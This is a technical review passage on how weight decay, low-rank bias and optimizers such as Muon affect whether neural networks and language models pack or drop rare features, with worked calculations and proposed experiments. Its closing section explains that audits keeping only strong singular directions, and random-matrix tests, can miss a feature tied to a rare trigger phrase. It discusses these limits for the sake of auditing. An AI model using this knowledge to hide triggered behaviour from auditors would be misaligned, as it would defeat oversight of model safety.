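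### Features that help to reconstruct each other

The features in that sweep were independent, but words in real text are correlated. A passage that mentions January, for example, is more likely to mention February than August. Prieto and colleagues show that such correlations can make interference contribute to the correct answer, which they call constructive interference.

As a simplified example, suppose each month's value is the amount by which a passage mentions it more or less than average, and these values follow a cosine around the year. In a passage centered on January, January has the value 1, February and December 0.87, March and November 0.5, April and October 0, and July −1. All twelve values depend on the position of one point on a circle, so two dimensions are enough to store them.

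Now place the twelve directions 30 degrees apart around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. A linear readout of January receives the following contributions:

| Source | Contribution to the January readout |
|---|---|
| January itself | 0.17 |
| February and December | 0.25 |
| March and November | 0.08 |
| April and October | 0 |
| May and September | 0.08 |
| June and August | 0.25 |
| July | 0.17 |

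These add up to 1, the correct value. The summer months add to the total because their values and their overlaps with January are both negative, so the products are positive. Five sixths of the readout comes from interference, so without it the readout would be too low.

This arrangement needs much less weight. The twelve squared lengths add up to 2, the number of dimensions. If the months were independent, a network could store them as six opposite pairs and use a ReLU to remove the interference, but each direction would need a length of about 1, for a total squared length of about 12. Prieto and colleagues make the same comparison for d features in m dimensions. Filtering out interference takes a squared Frobenius norm of about d. Projecting correlated features onto m shared directions takes only m, because WᵀW is then a projection, whose diagonal entries add up to its rank. For 10,000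 features in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, so weight decay strongly favors projection.

However, the two solutions store different information. Projection discards any variation outside the m shared directions. When a feature is active alone, the fraction of its value that is recovered equals the squared length of its direction, which in this example averages 200/10,000, or 0.02. If the features were independent and varied equally, projection would keep only 2 percent of their variance. Whether the lower norm comes from packing features together or dropping them therefore depends on how much of each feature can be predicted from the features usually active with it.

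Prieto and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, excluding common function words. They recorded which words appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, treated each word as an on/off feature, and trained a toy autoencoder with a ReLU to reconstruct all the features. With 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two month directions were perpendicular. The direction for "Christmas" lay near December's, so a mention of December raised the readout for "Christmas". When a passage listed all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly canceled.

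The model relied almost entirely on context to reconstruct rarer words. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² near zero when presented alone but above 0.5 in real passages. Interference improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the test passages that contained it. When related words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias kept "Beatles" out of the output.

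The evidence on weight decay itself is less direct. Without decay, the words clustered clearly by meaning in a layer with 200 dimensions but less clearly in one with 800. With a decay of 4, the clusters reappeared at 800 dimensions and persisted over a wider range of widths. Prieto and colleagues take this as a sign that decay favors shared directions. But they judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the word directions and compared only two decay strengths.

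They also found that words with an R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, so a word's direction can reflect its meaning even when the network has lost most of the information about whether the word is present. In one model with 800 dimensions, 522 words met an R² threshold of 0.5 with a linear decoder, another 4,073 met it only with a nonlinear decoder, and the remaining 5,405 met it with neither. The model therefore held nearly six recoverable words per dimension but left out more than half of the vocabulary. The experiments do not compare these counts with and without weight decay, so they do not settle whether decay packs features together or drops them.

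### What the components in the multi-task study count

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, makes the most explicit claim that weight decay packs things together. Grokking is a sudden, delayed improvement on new examples after a network has memorized its training data. Xu trained small transformers on two or three arithmetic tasks at once: adding two numbers, multiplying them, and in some runs adding their squares, always keeping the remainder after division by 97. Every run with weight decay learned all its tasks, and no run without it did.

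Xu then asked how many components it takes to rebuild the trained network, with these results (averages over three runs):

| Weight decay | Components, two tasks | Components, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Stronger weight decay mostly went with fewer components, although the number for two tasks was lowest at a decay of 0.5. Xu concludes that decay acts as a "compression pressure" that packs the tasks more tightly.

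Each component is a direction in the space of all the network's weights, not a feature or a direction in a layer. Xu saved the roughly 300,000 weights at regular intervals during training, treated each saved copy as a point in a 300,000-dimensional space, and found the main directions along which the weights had moved. The table gives the number of these directions needed to rebuild a network that gets more than 90 percent of new examples right on every task. A single direction can change every entry of every weight matrix.

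The matrices themselves did not become low-rank in the sense relevant here. When Xu kept only the 64 largest of the 128 singular values of the change in each matrix, accuracy fell to chance. Xu distinguishes this "parameter-space superposition" from the superposition of features in activations.

The count also depends on the path training took, not just the final weights. The difference between the final and starting weights is a single vector, so moving from the starting weights along that one direction would reproduce any trained network exactly. A run that moved in a straight line would need one component, but a run that reached the same weights by a curved path could need several. With two tasks, networks took about 13,000 steps to generalize at a weight decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1. The longer runs had more time to change direction, which could explain their higher counts even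 if the final networks store the tasks the same way.

The study shows that weight decay changes how these networks learn, but not that it packs more features into each dimension. The study could hardly have detected dropped features either, because its count covers only networks that had learned every task, and it did not measure which features they used.

### Five features at different depths

The number of layers the penalty covers affects the answer. In the toy autoencoder, the squared norm of W equals the sum of the singular values of WᵀW, which is the penalty for two layers. Deeper networks have a different penalty. The calculation below applies the Schatten formula for deep linear networks to five features, and it does not come from a published study.

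Let A be the map from the feature values to the numbers that enter the final ReLU. If L linear layers compute A with the smallest possible weights, the penalty per layer is the sum of A's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Suppose every feature the network keeps has a readout gain of one, meaning that a feature with value 1 adds exactly 1 to its own readout before the bias and the ReLU. When five features have unit-length directions arranged in a pentagon, A has two nonzero singular values, both 2.5.

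| Arrangement | Dimensions | Singular values | L = 2 | L = 10 | Limit of large L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in a pentagon | 2 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Two features alone, three dropped | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Five perpendicular features | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the number of features kept, and sharing dimensions does not reduce it. This holds for any arrangement, because the singular values of a matrix always add up to at least the sum of its diagonal entries, and each feature with a gain of one puts a 1 on the diagonal. With very many layers, the penalty per layer depends only on the number of dimensions. If d features share r dimensions equally, the singular values are all d/r, and the penalty per layer is

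r · (d/r)^(2/L) = r^(1−2/L) · d^(2/L).

As depth grows, the exponent on the number of features falls from 1 to 0, and the exponent on the number of dimensions rises from 0 to 1.

Extra features still add to the training objective in a deep network, because the objective contains the total squared norm over all layers. If the penalty is λ/2 times that total, keeping the three extra features in the pentagon adds 3λ at L = 2 and 2.0λ at L = 10, and the increase approaches 2 ln(2.5)·λ, or about 1.8λ, as L grows. Giving the five features separate dimensions instead of a pentagon adds nothing at L = 2 but 13λ at L = 10, and this difference keeps growing with depth. Depth therefore raises the penalty for using more dimensions much more than it lowers the penalty for keeping more features.

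The effect is larger in a crowded layer. Take 1,000 features that share 100 dimensions equally. At L = 2, dropping one feature lowers the penalty by λ, and removing one dimension while keeping every feature leaves it unchanged. At L = 10, dropping one feature lowers the penalty by about 0.16λ, and removing one dimension while keeping every feature lowers it by about 6.3λ. By this calculation, a shallow penalty should mostly drop features, while a deep one should first pack them into fewer dimensions.

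This result assumes that all the layers before the final ReLU are linear. In a real network, the ReLUs between layers change both what the network can compute and the penalty for computing it. The calculation also ignores the error from interference, which rises as more features share the same dimensions. Finally, it uses a gain of one, which is too low for an exact pentagon code. If the biases cancel all the interference, the gain has to be 1.45, which raises the penalty at L = 2 from 5 to 7.2, more than the penalty for separate dimensions. At L = 10 the pentagon's penalty is 2.59, still about half that of five separate dimensions.

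### Whether the loss allows a feature to be dropped

A penalty can remove a feature only if dropping the feature reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. Under squared error, decoding an on/off feature as 0 adds p to the expected error, where p is the probability that the feature is on. In the five-feature example, dropping three features therefore adds 3p. If we ignore interference, packing them is better when p exceeds λ at L = 2, or about 0.61λ in the limit of many layers. Features much rarer than that should disappear at any depth.

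Other losses rise more when a network drops a feature. In the classifiers that pass ten classes through five dimensions, each class makes up a tenth of the examples, so losing one would leave a large error. The penalty can then reduce the number of dimensions without removing a class. The network with 50 neurons and 100 features kept all its features only when the loss raised errors to a power greater than two. Part of the disagreement between the two positions may therefore come from comparing tasks with different losses.

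Language models use cross-entropy with a softmax, which turns the scores for all tokens into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* suggests that the softmax could explain why rare tokens keep their directions despite positive weight decay. A token whose direction has length zero gets a score of 0 on every input, unless the output layer has a bias. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the token still gets some probability, which adds to the loss even when another token is correct.

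Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and 50,000 others have a score of 0. The correct token's probability is 31 percent. If the others' scores fall to −5, it rises to 98.5 percent. The network can produce these negative scores by giving the unlikely tokens directions that point away from the activation vector. Nonzero directions therefore lower the loss even for tokens that almost never occur.

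But thousands of rare tokens could all get their negative scores from the same direction. Their rows in the output head would have substantial length, yet the model could not tell the tokens apart when it needed one of them. Cross-entropy is therefore a better explanation for why the rows do not vanish than for why each token should stay distinguishable. The slides for a talk on *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* give another possible reason for packing, that predicting a token requires only a small fraction of all the tokens as context. This sparsity would keep interference low.

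### Weight decay in attention layers

Attention heads in transformers are a natural two-layer case, because the query and key matrices act only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied how weight decay affects these products.

They prove that, with a squared-norm penalty on both factors, every local minimum is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, among matrices whose rank the head allows. They also prove that under gradient flow the two penalized losses approach each other exponentially fast, as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank can therefore begin long before training converges, which matters for language models because their training usually stops well short of convergence. The proof holds for any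 differentiable loss and does not require tiny initial weights.

They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using AdamW, the version of Adam with decoupled weight decay. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 percent of the sum of all of them. The rank of both products fell as weight decay on the attention layers increased, and results were similar for a vision transformer.

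Kobayashi and colleagues varied the decay on the attention layers separately from the decay on the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Decay on feed-forward layers | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
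| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Moderate weight decay in the attention layers helped slightly, and stronger decay undid part or all of the gain. This is consistent with decay removing directions of little use first and useful ones later, but the differences are small and perplexity does not show which features the model lost.

They also examined the trained weights of Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In nearly every attention head, half the sum of the two squared norms was almost equal to the nuclear norm of the product, as the theory predicts. But this equality only shows that the two factors are balanced, which can be true even when their product has full rank.

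Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements on larger and more recent designs, training models with up to 4 billion parameters. More decay again meant lower rank, but at the default strength of 0.1, the products in a 1-billion-parameter model stayed near full rank, contrary to the earlier result. Full rank here is the most that a head's small inner dimension allows, which is far below the model's width. At a decay of 1.0, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, while the value-output product stayed close to full rank. In their Llama-style models, the rank of the value-output product hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0, but above that it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

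The two products are under the same kind of penalty, so they must respond differently because of how the rest of the network uses them. A head may need only a few properties of the tokens to set where it attends, but many more to pass on their content. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise found far fewer parts in use in the query matrix of their model's second layer than in its value matrix. On this reading, weight decay at ordinary strength removes directions that the task hardly uses, and it neither packs together nor drops many features in the part of attention that carries them.

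Han and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the activations, one to classify film reviews as positive or negative and another to classify news articles by topic. Both probes tended to be more accurate in models trained with stronger decay, at every layer. This is evidence that decay does not destroy common features and may make them easier to read. Because sentiment and topic are broad properties that occur throughout the training text, the result does not show what happened to rare features.

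Two other results hint at a loss of rarer information. Stronger decay narrowed the gap between the error on training text and on new text, so the models retained less information specific to their training data. When a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 140 tokens per parameter, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased its error on new text from 2.61 to 2.71, yet the model with more decay still performed better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Decay could have removed rare features while making common ones easier to use, but it could also have slowed learning in general. Neither study counts the features that a decoder can recover, so they don't show which explanation is right.

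### A test with known features

An experiment that varies weight decay and depth while counting recoverable features directly could settle the question. A toy autoencoder with a width of 100 and 1,000 features of known, uneven frequency would be enough to start. Researchers would place two, four or ten linear layers before the final ReLU, give each layer its own weights, and raise the decay gradually from zero. For each trained model, they would record the stable rank of the whole map and the number of features that a decoder recovers above a fixed R².

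Shi and colleagues offer a suitable measure, which is the number of features that a chosen class of decoders can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. The class must be fixed because a more flexible decoder could recover more features from the same layer. But the ratio alone can mislead. If weight decay cut the dimensions in use from 100 to 50 and the recovered features from 400 to 250, the number of features per used dimension would rise from 4 to 5 even though the network had lost 150 features. The results therefore have to include both the ratio and the number of recovered features, and that number should be given separately for common and rare features.

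If weight decay packs features together, the rank should fall while the number of recovered features stays about the same. If it drops them, the number of recovered features should fall, with the rarest disappearing first. The depth calculation predicts that two-layer networks mostly drop features. With ten layers, it predicts packing over a wide range of decay strengths, until the decay becomes strong enough to remove the rarest features too.

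Two more comparisons would test the other explanations. Repeating the runs with errors raised to the fourth power would show whether networks pack features they would otherwise drop when the loss penalizes dropping features more heavily. Repeating them with correlated features would show how much constructive interference contributes, but only if researchers test each feature both in its usual context and alone. Otherwise, an average R² over ordinary inputs would not detect features that have lost their own signal and that the decoder recovers only from their companions.

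The experiment could also be run on a transformer. Prieto and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to output, at every position in a text, the set of words that had appeared so far. The correct features are known in that task, but they report results for only one weight decay strength, 0.05. Training the same model at several strengths, including zero, would show whether attention layers lose rank before they stop representing some of the words. For an ordinary language model, researchers could insert invented words into the training text at chosen frequencies and test which of them can still be distinguished from the activations. They would need to compare models with similar prediction error, because a model that has learned less will also have fewer features to recover.

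## Are the weak directions of trained weights noise or rare features?

Trained weight matrices usually have full rank, with a few large singular values and many small ones. If training keeps only a few directions, the weak directions, those with small singular values, must be leftover noise. But they are an obvious place to look for rare features if networks hold thousands of them, because rare features produce little gradient.

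### A low-rank part plus noise

On the noise account, a trained matrix is the sum of three parts:

W = cW₀ + S + N.

In the noise account, a trained weight matrix is W = cW₀ + S + N. W₀ is the random starting matrix, and c is the fraction of it that remains after weight decay. S is a low-rank matrix that contains everything the network has learned, and N is the noise that builds up from training on random batches. Suppose W is 1,000 by 1,000 and S has rank 10. Random matrices have full rank, so W has rank 1,000 even though the network learned only ten directions. On this account, a high measured rank is not evidence against low-rank bias. The account fits the earlier finding by Balzano and colleagues that most singular values of the change in the weights stay small.

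Weight decay erases most of the starting weights over a long training run, but noise can replace them. Suppose AdamW runs for 100,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. Each step multiplies the old weights by 0.99997, so about 5 percent of the starting matrix remains. If a weight's gradient is pure noise, the weight still moves up or down by about the learning rate at each step. These random steps balance the decay when the weights have a standard deviation of about √(0.0003/(2 × 0.1)), or 0.04. Developers often initialize weights with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so noise alone could maintain a full-rank tail.

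Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) show in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* that gradient descent can also ignore noise in the data. They reduced images of handwritten digits to 20 principal components, surrounded them with random noise and trained a two-layer convolutional network to classify them. As the noise grew, the rank of the images rose sharply, but the rank of the network's filters stayed near 20. They also prove that, for two classes with K patterns each and small starting weights, the stable rank of the filters approaches 2K even when noise raises the stable rank of the data far above that.

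However, in this theorem all the patterns of a class are equally common, and the noise is unrelated to the labels. The theorem shows that training can leave out useless directions, but it does not cover useful directions that are rarely needed.

### The random-matrix test

Random matrix theory predicts the singular values of a large matrix whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix has a rows and b columns, with b at least as large as a, nearly all of them lie between

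s(√b − √a) and s(√b + √a).

If a matrix has 1,000 rows, 4,000 columns and independent random entries with standard deviation s = 0.01, its singular values range from about 0.32 to 0.95, and the Marchenko–Pastur law gives their distribution within that range. In trained weights, singular values outside the range are evidence of learning, while those inside it form the bulk, which the noise account treats as random.

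In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) applied this test to BERT, Pythia and Llama language models. The query, key and value matrices had singular values well above the range, while the attention-output matrices stayed close to it. The matrices that lead into and out of Pythia's feed-forward layers also had singular values below the range. Such small outliers can occur only in matrices that are not square, because the range for a square matrix starts at zero.

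To check that the outliers reflect learning, Staats and colleagues compared each singular direction with the principal directions of the layer's inputs. In one BERT matrix with 768 input dimensions, the outlying directions at both ends had a cosine above 0.5 with some principal direction, while the best match expected by chance is a little over 0.1. Directions inside the bulk matched the inputs much less well. In Pythia, the strongest directions began to match the inputs within the first 1,000 updates, and the weakest ones in the feed-forward layers only late in training. The late match fits the idea that weak directions hold what the network learns last, but it does not show that what it learns last is rare.

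The test can also miss learned directions. Suppose training adds one direction of strength θ to the 1,000 × 4,000 random matrix above, so that W = N + θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. Random matrix theory shows that this produces an outlier only if θ exceeds s(ab)^(1/4), which is 0.45 here. At θ = 0.4, the singular values look the same as before, yet the network can easily use the direction. When the input is v, the learned part of the output along u is 0.4, and the noise there has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The signal is 40 times the noise for anyone who knows u and v.

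### Many features can look like noise

A layer full of features can have the same spectrum as a random matrix. Let the columns of W be d feature directions of length 1 that point in random directions in m dimensions. Each entry has a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so by the formula above, the singular values lie between √(d/m) − 1 and √(d/m) + 1. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ are their squares, which lie between (√(d/m) − 1)² and (√(d/m) + 1)².

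| Features per dimension, d/m | Range of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ | Stable rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.25m |
| 4 | 1 to 9 | 0.44m |
| 25 | 16 to 36 | 0.69m |
| 100 | 81 to 121 | 0.83m |

A matrix of random numbers with no learned content has the same eigenvalues. A later version of the work by Staats and colleagues, also titled *Small Singular Values Matter*, treats agreement with random matrix theory as evidence of randomness. That inference fails if the network has learned many features whose directions are close to random. Staats and colleagues also fit the predicted range to each matrix's own variance, so learning that raises the variance of all entries equally would shift the range rather than push eigenvalues outside it.

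In this example, the weak directions hold a small part of nearly every feature, rather than noise or rare features. With four features per dimension, the weakest tenth of the directions contains about 3 percent of the total squared length of the features, and the strongest tenth contains about 19 percent. Deleting the weakest tenth would slightly shorten nearly every feature, common or rare. So a third possibility is that weak directions hold a small share of everything the layer represents.

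### Removing the small singular values

Setting singular values to zero and measuring the effect on the network's performance gives more direct evidence. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They set one group at a time to zero in all the matrices of one type in Pythia, then measured perplexity on text from books.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage, but still some. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle of the spectrum. The later version reports more generally that removing values outside the random-matrix range raises perplexity far more than removing values inside it.

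A direction with a small singular value can still matter because a layer's output also depends on the size of its input. An input of 10 along a direction with singular value 0.3 produces an output of 3, while an input of 1 along a direction with singular value 1 produces an output of 1. If the inputs along a weak direction are usually large, deleting that direction affects ordinary text, so the damage is weak evidence that the direction holds rare features.

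Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of removing small singular values. According to Staats and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that removing them from chosen layers, a method called layer-selective rank reduction, could improve a language model's performance, while Hsu and colleagues (2022) found that small singular values were essential. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which only Hsu and colleagues did before compressing their models.

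They tested this explanation by fine-tuning BERT to answer yes/no questions. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but it fell sharply when they removed them after. In the later version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential group after fine-tuning.

They conclude that fine-tuning makes the small singular values important. But when the values are removed before fine-tuning, the model has a chance to repair the damage during training, which it doesn't have when they are removed afterward. The comparison therefore cannot separate what fine-tuning stored in the weak directions from what it could have rebuilt elsewhere. Separating the two would require removing the same values from a model before and after fine-tuning and testing both versions on a shared task without further training.

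Staats and colleagues also show that a network can depend on directions it never learned. They trained two small image classifiers, one in the usual way and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal network reached 53.5 percent accuracy and the frozen one 46 percent. They then removed singular values from the first two layers until 80 percent of their sum was gone. The normal network still reached 50 percent, but the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had been trained to use the features that the random weights produced. So if removing a direction lowers accuracy, the network uses that direction, but training may not have put anything there.

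Average perplexity is also a poor measure of what happens to rare features. Suppose the weak directions hold facts that matter for one token in 10,000, and removing these directions raises the loss on those tokens by 5, which makes the correct answer about 150 times less likely. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, and perplexity by 0.05 percent. Staats and colleagues did not measure common and rare inputs separately, so their experiments could have missed an effect like this. The experiments show that some small singular values matter, but not that the corresponding directions hold rare features.

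### Facts stored in weights

Theories of how networks store facts make the link between rank and capacity more precise. A simple model is the linear associative memory. Each fact pairs an input, such as a country, with an output, such as its capital. If fact i has the input direction eᵢ and the output direction uᵢ, the matrix

W = Σᵢ uᵢeᵢᵀ

stores all the facts at once. To recall one, multiply W by the input and choose the output whose direction has the largest inner product with the result.

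*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that an m × m matrix can store a number of facts proportional to m², apart from logarithmic factors, if the directions are random. If the directions had to be perpendicular, it could store only m. When N facts are stored, the correct output scores about 1. Each fact also contributes about 1/m to a wrong output's score, and because the signs are random, these contributions add up to about √N/m. With a width of 1,000 and 10,000 facts, a typical wrong score is 0.1 and the highest of the 10,000 is around 0.4, so the correct output still scores highest even with ten times as many facts as dimensions.

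Limiting a matrix's rank reduces this capacity proportionally. Nichani and colleagues show that a matrix of rank r can store on the order of rm facts. Restricting the inputs to r dimensions raises their typical overlap from 1/√m to 1/√r, so a typical wrong score rises from √N/m to √(N/(rm)). For example, a matrix of width 1,000 and rank 100 can hold only 1,000 facts with the same interference that a full-rank matrix has with 10,000. A network that needs most of its capacity for facts therefore cannot use only a few directions. This agrees with the earlier count of how many features a low-rank layer can compute.

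Nichani and colleagues trained such memories until they recalled at least 99 percent of the facts, and the largest number of facts they could store grew in line with the theoretical capacity. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) reports that one-layer transformers trained by gradient descent can also approach the optimal capacity in some settings. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a simplified attention model first learns which answers fit a type of question and only later learns the answer for each subject. Stopping training between these stages would produce plausible but wrong answers.

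### Optimizers that strengthen weak directions

Before each update, Muon, an optimizer for large language models, sets all the nonzero singular values of the gradient to roughly the same size, so that weak directions change the weights as much as strong ones. If the weak directions were mostly noise, strengthening them should make training worse.

In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) analyze its effect on rare facts. Their model is again a linear associative memory with random directions, but the frequency pᵢ of the i-th most common fact is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. At the start of training, the negative gradient is approximately Σᵢ pᵢuᵢeᵢᵀ, so rare facts contribute very little to it.

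After one step of plain gradient descent, the correct answer for fact i has a score proportional to pᵢ. The input for fact i also overlaps with that of the most common fact by about 1/√m, which gives the most common fact's answer a score proportional to p₁/√m. The correct answer scores higher only if pᵢ is larger than p₁/√m, so i must be below about m^(1/(2α)). For a width of 1,000 and α = 1.5, this is ten facts. Kim and colleagues prove that one step of Muon can recover the first m^(1+1/(2α)) facts, or 10,000 in this example, ignoring logarithmic factors.

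Plain gradient descent catches up with more steps. The table shows the number of facts recovered for α = 1.5, calculated from formulas by Kim and colleagues. The formulas use a simplified gradient and assume that all the data is available at every step.

| Steps | Plain gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m^0.33 | m^1.33 |
| 2 | m^0.67 | m^1.56 |
| 3 | m^1.00 | m^1.70 |
| 4 | m^1.33 | m^1.80 |

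Both methods approach the limit of m², so in this model the strength of a direction affects how soon the network learns a fact, not whether it can ever learn it.

The advantage also depends on the batch size, because strengthening weak directions helps only when the batch contains the rare facts that those directions represent. A batch of B examples rarely contains facts much less frequent than 1/B, so neither method can reliably recover more than about B^(1/α) facts in one step. At a width of 1,000 and α = 1.5, plain gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at about 30 examples, while Muon continues to benefit up to about a million.

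The theorem is of little use for a layer this narrow, because its logarithmic factor is about 30,000 at this width, more than the 10,000 facts to be recovered. The support for these exponents at practical sizes comes from simulations, in which Kim and colleagues found the predicted growth.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, found the same pattern in a transformer with 160 million parameters. They trained it on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Whether trained with Muon, Adam or plain gradient descent with momentum, the model learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly. For people who appeared rarely, it did best with Muon and worst with plain gradient descent. When they trained the same type of model on web text, Muon also produced more even singular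 values than Adam.

Most of Muon's benefit came from using it on the value, attention output and feed-forward matrices. On web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam everywhere and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. It was 3.89 with Muon only on queries and keys, and 3.59 with Muon only on values, attention outputs and feed-forward layers. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that queries and keys need few directions while values and outputs need many.

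The attention-output matrix shows how hard it is to interpret a spectrum. Using Muon for this matrix alone lowered the loss from 3.92 to 3.77, a larger gain than using it for the query and key matrices together. Yet in the models that Staats and colleagues studied, the attention-output matrices looked nearly random, and removing any one group of singular values had little effect on perplexity for most groups. These matrices may have learned little, or they may store many facts that have little effect on average perplexity. The two studies also used different models and optimizers, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

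The theory of Wang, Zhang and colleagues assumes that the directions for different facts are perpendicular, which rules out superposition. They defend this assumption with measurements from Llama 3, where the average angle between the directions for 3,000 facts is close to 90 degrees. But the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is also typically within about one degree of 90, even when there are far more directions than dimensions. Kim and colleagues do not need to assume that the directions are perpendicular.

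The results for Muon are good evidence that the weak directions of gradients carry information about rare facts, but weaker evidence that the weak directions of trained weights do. Muon is designed to make the spectrum of its updates more even, so an even spectrum in the trained weights does not show what each direction contains. A network trained with Adam could also store rare facts in the same strong directions as common ones.

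### How many dimensions activations fill

If weak weight directions carried only noise, a layer might still produce activations in every dimension, but the rest of the network should not need all those dimensions. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured both the variance of activations and how much of it a model needs. The residual stream in the table is the activation vector that runs through a transformer, with each layer adding its output to it. The first column describes several model families, and the other two describe Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096.

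| Activations | Dimensions needed for 99% of variance | Singular values above 5% of the largest | Dimensions needed to recover 95% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | About 60% | 1,174 | 25.0% |
| Feed-forward outputs | Over 90% | 3,276 | 78.1% |
| Residual stream | Over 90% | 3,943 | 85.9% |

The last column compares the model's normal loss with its loss when the activations are set to zero. Closing 95 percent of the gap between the two losses takes the strongest 25 percent of dimensions for the attention outputs and 86 percent for the residual stream. This is strong evidence that the network uses most of its residual stream's dimensions, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that all but a few directions are noise.

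Attention outputs use fewer dimensions, about a quarter of the width, but that is still about a thousand. Wang, Ge and colleagues trace this to the attention-output matrix, which shrinks many directions. A later version of their paper, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, attributes it to overlap between the subspaces that different attention heads write to.

Keeping enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance can still discard many rare features. Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions with an average variance of 1 each, for a total of 4,096. A feature that adds a vector of length 10 to one activation in 100,000 contributes about 0.001 to that total, so the discarded 1 percent could contain around 40,000 such features. This calculation doesn't show that a real model has features in the discarded directions.

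### A test with facts of known frequency

The biographies used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues would suit a decisive test, because the frequency of every fact is known. Researchers would save the starting weights and train the network with AdamW. The learning rates and weight decay determine exactly how much of the starting matrix remains after training, so they could subtract that remainder and analyze only what training added. They would then remove the weakest directions of the learned part and test recall of the facts at each frequency.

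Accuracy alone would be misleading, because rare facts are probably easier to disrupt. Suppose the correct answer scores 5 points higher than the next best for a common fact, but only half a point higher for a rare one. A change that moves scores by about a point will change many answers about rare facts but few about common ones, even if it has nothing to do with the rare facts. Researchers should therefore measure the percentage by which the gap between the two scores shrinks.

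| What the weak directions hold | Lead lost on common facts | Lead lost on rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | About none | About none |
| Rare facts | About none | Most of it |
| A small share of every fact | A few percent | About the same percentage |

If the weak directions add interference, removing them could increase the lead. As a control, researchers should add random changes of the same total size to the weights, to show how many answers flip only because their leads are small. In a separate test, they should remove only what remains of the starting weights. If performance falls, the network has learned to use some of its random starting weights, as the frozen image classifier did. Repeating the test with Muon would show whether the optimizer changes where rare facts are stored or only how quickly the network learns them.

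### What an audit can miss

An auditor who keeps only the strongest directions assumes that the weak ones are noise. If that is wrong, the simplified model may behave normally on almost every input but lack the feature that matters, such as one that responds to a rare trigger phrase. The random-matrix test may also miss such a feature, because a learned direction can be far stronger than the noise at its own readout and still produce no outlier.

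Staats and colleagues warn that removing small singular values from an aligned model could damage its alignment. They base this on a drop in BERT's accuracy on yes/no questions and did not test any safety behavior. Still, their removal experiments are enough reason not to assume that the removed components carry no information.

Tools that search activations can have a similar bias. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that many directions in sparse autoencoders never became active on attention outputs. Starting the learned directions within the strongest part of the activation space reduced this inactive share, and combining that with a different optimizer lowered it from 87 percent to below 1 percent in a dictionary of a million directions. But the language model's loss improved less than reconstruction did. They suggest that the method devotes more directions to the strong subspace, leaving fewer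 for anything outside it. They also count a direction as inactive if it never activates in 10 million tokens, so a direction for a rarer feature could look useless.

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can test it by running the full model and the simplified one on inputs that contain it. Without a particular trigger in mind, the auditor can run both models on a large and varied set of inputs and examine the cases where they differ most, instead of the average difference. This can reveal a rare feature in the discarded directions only if at least one of the inputs activates it.
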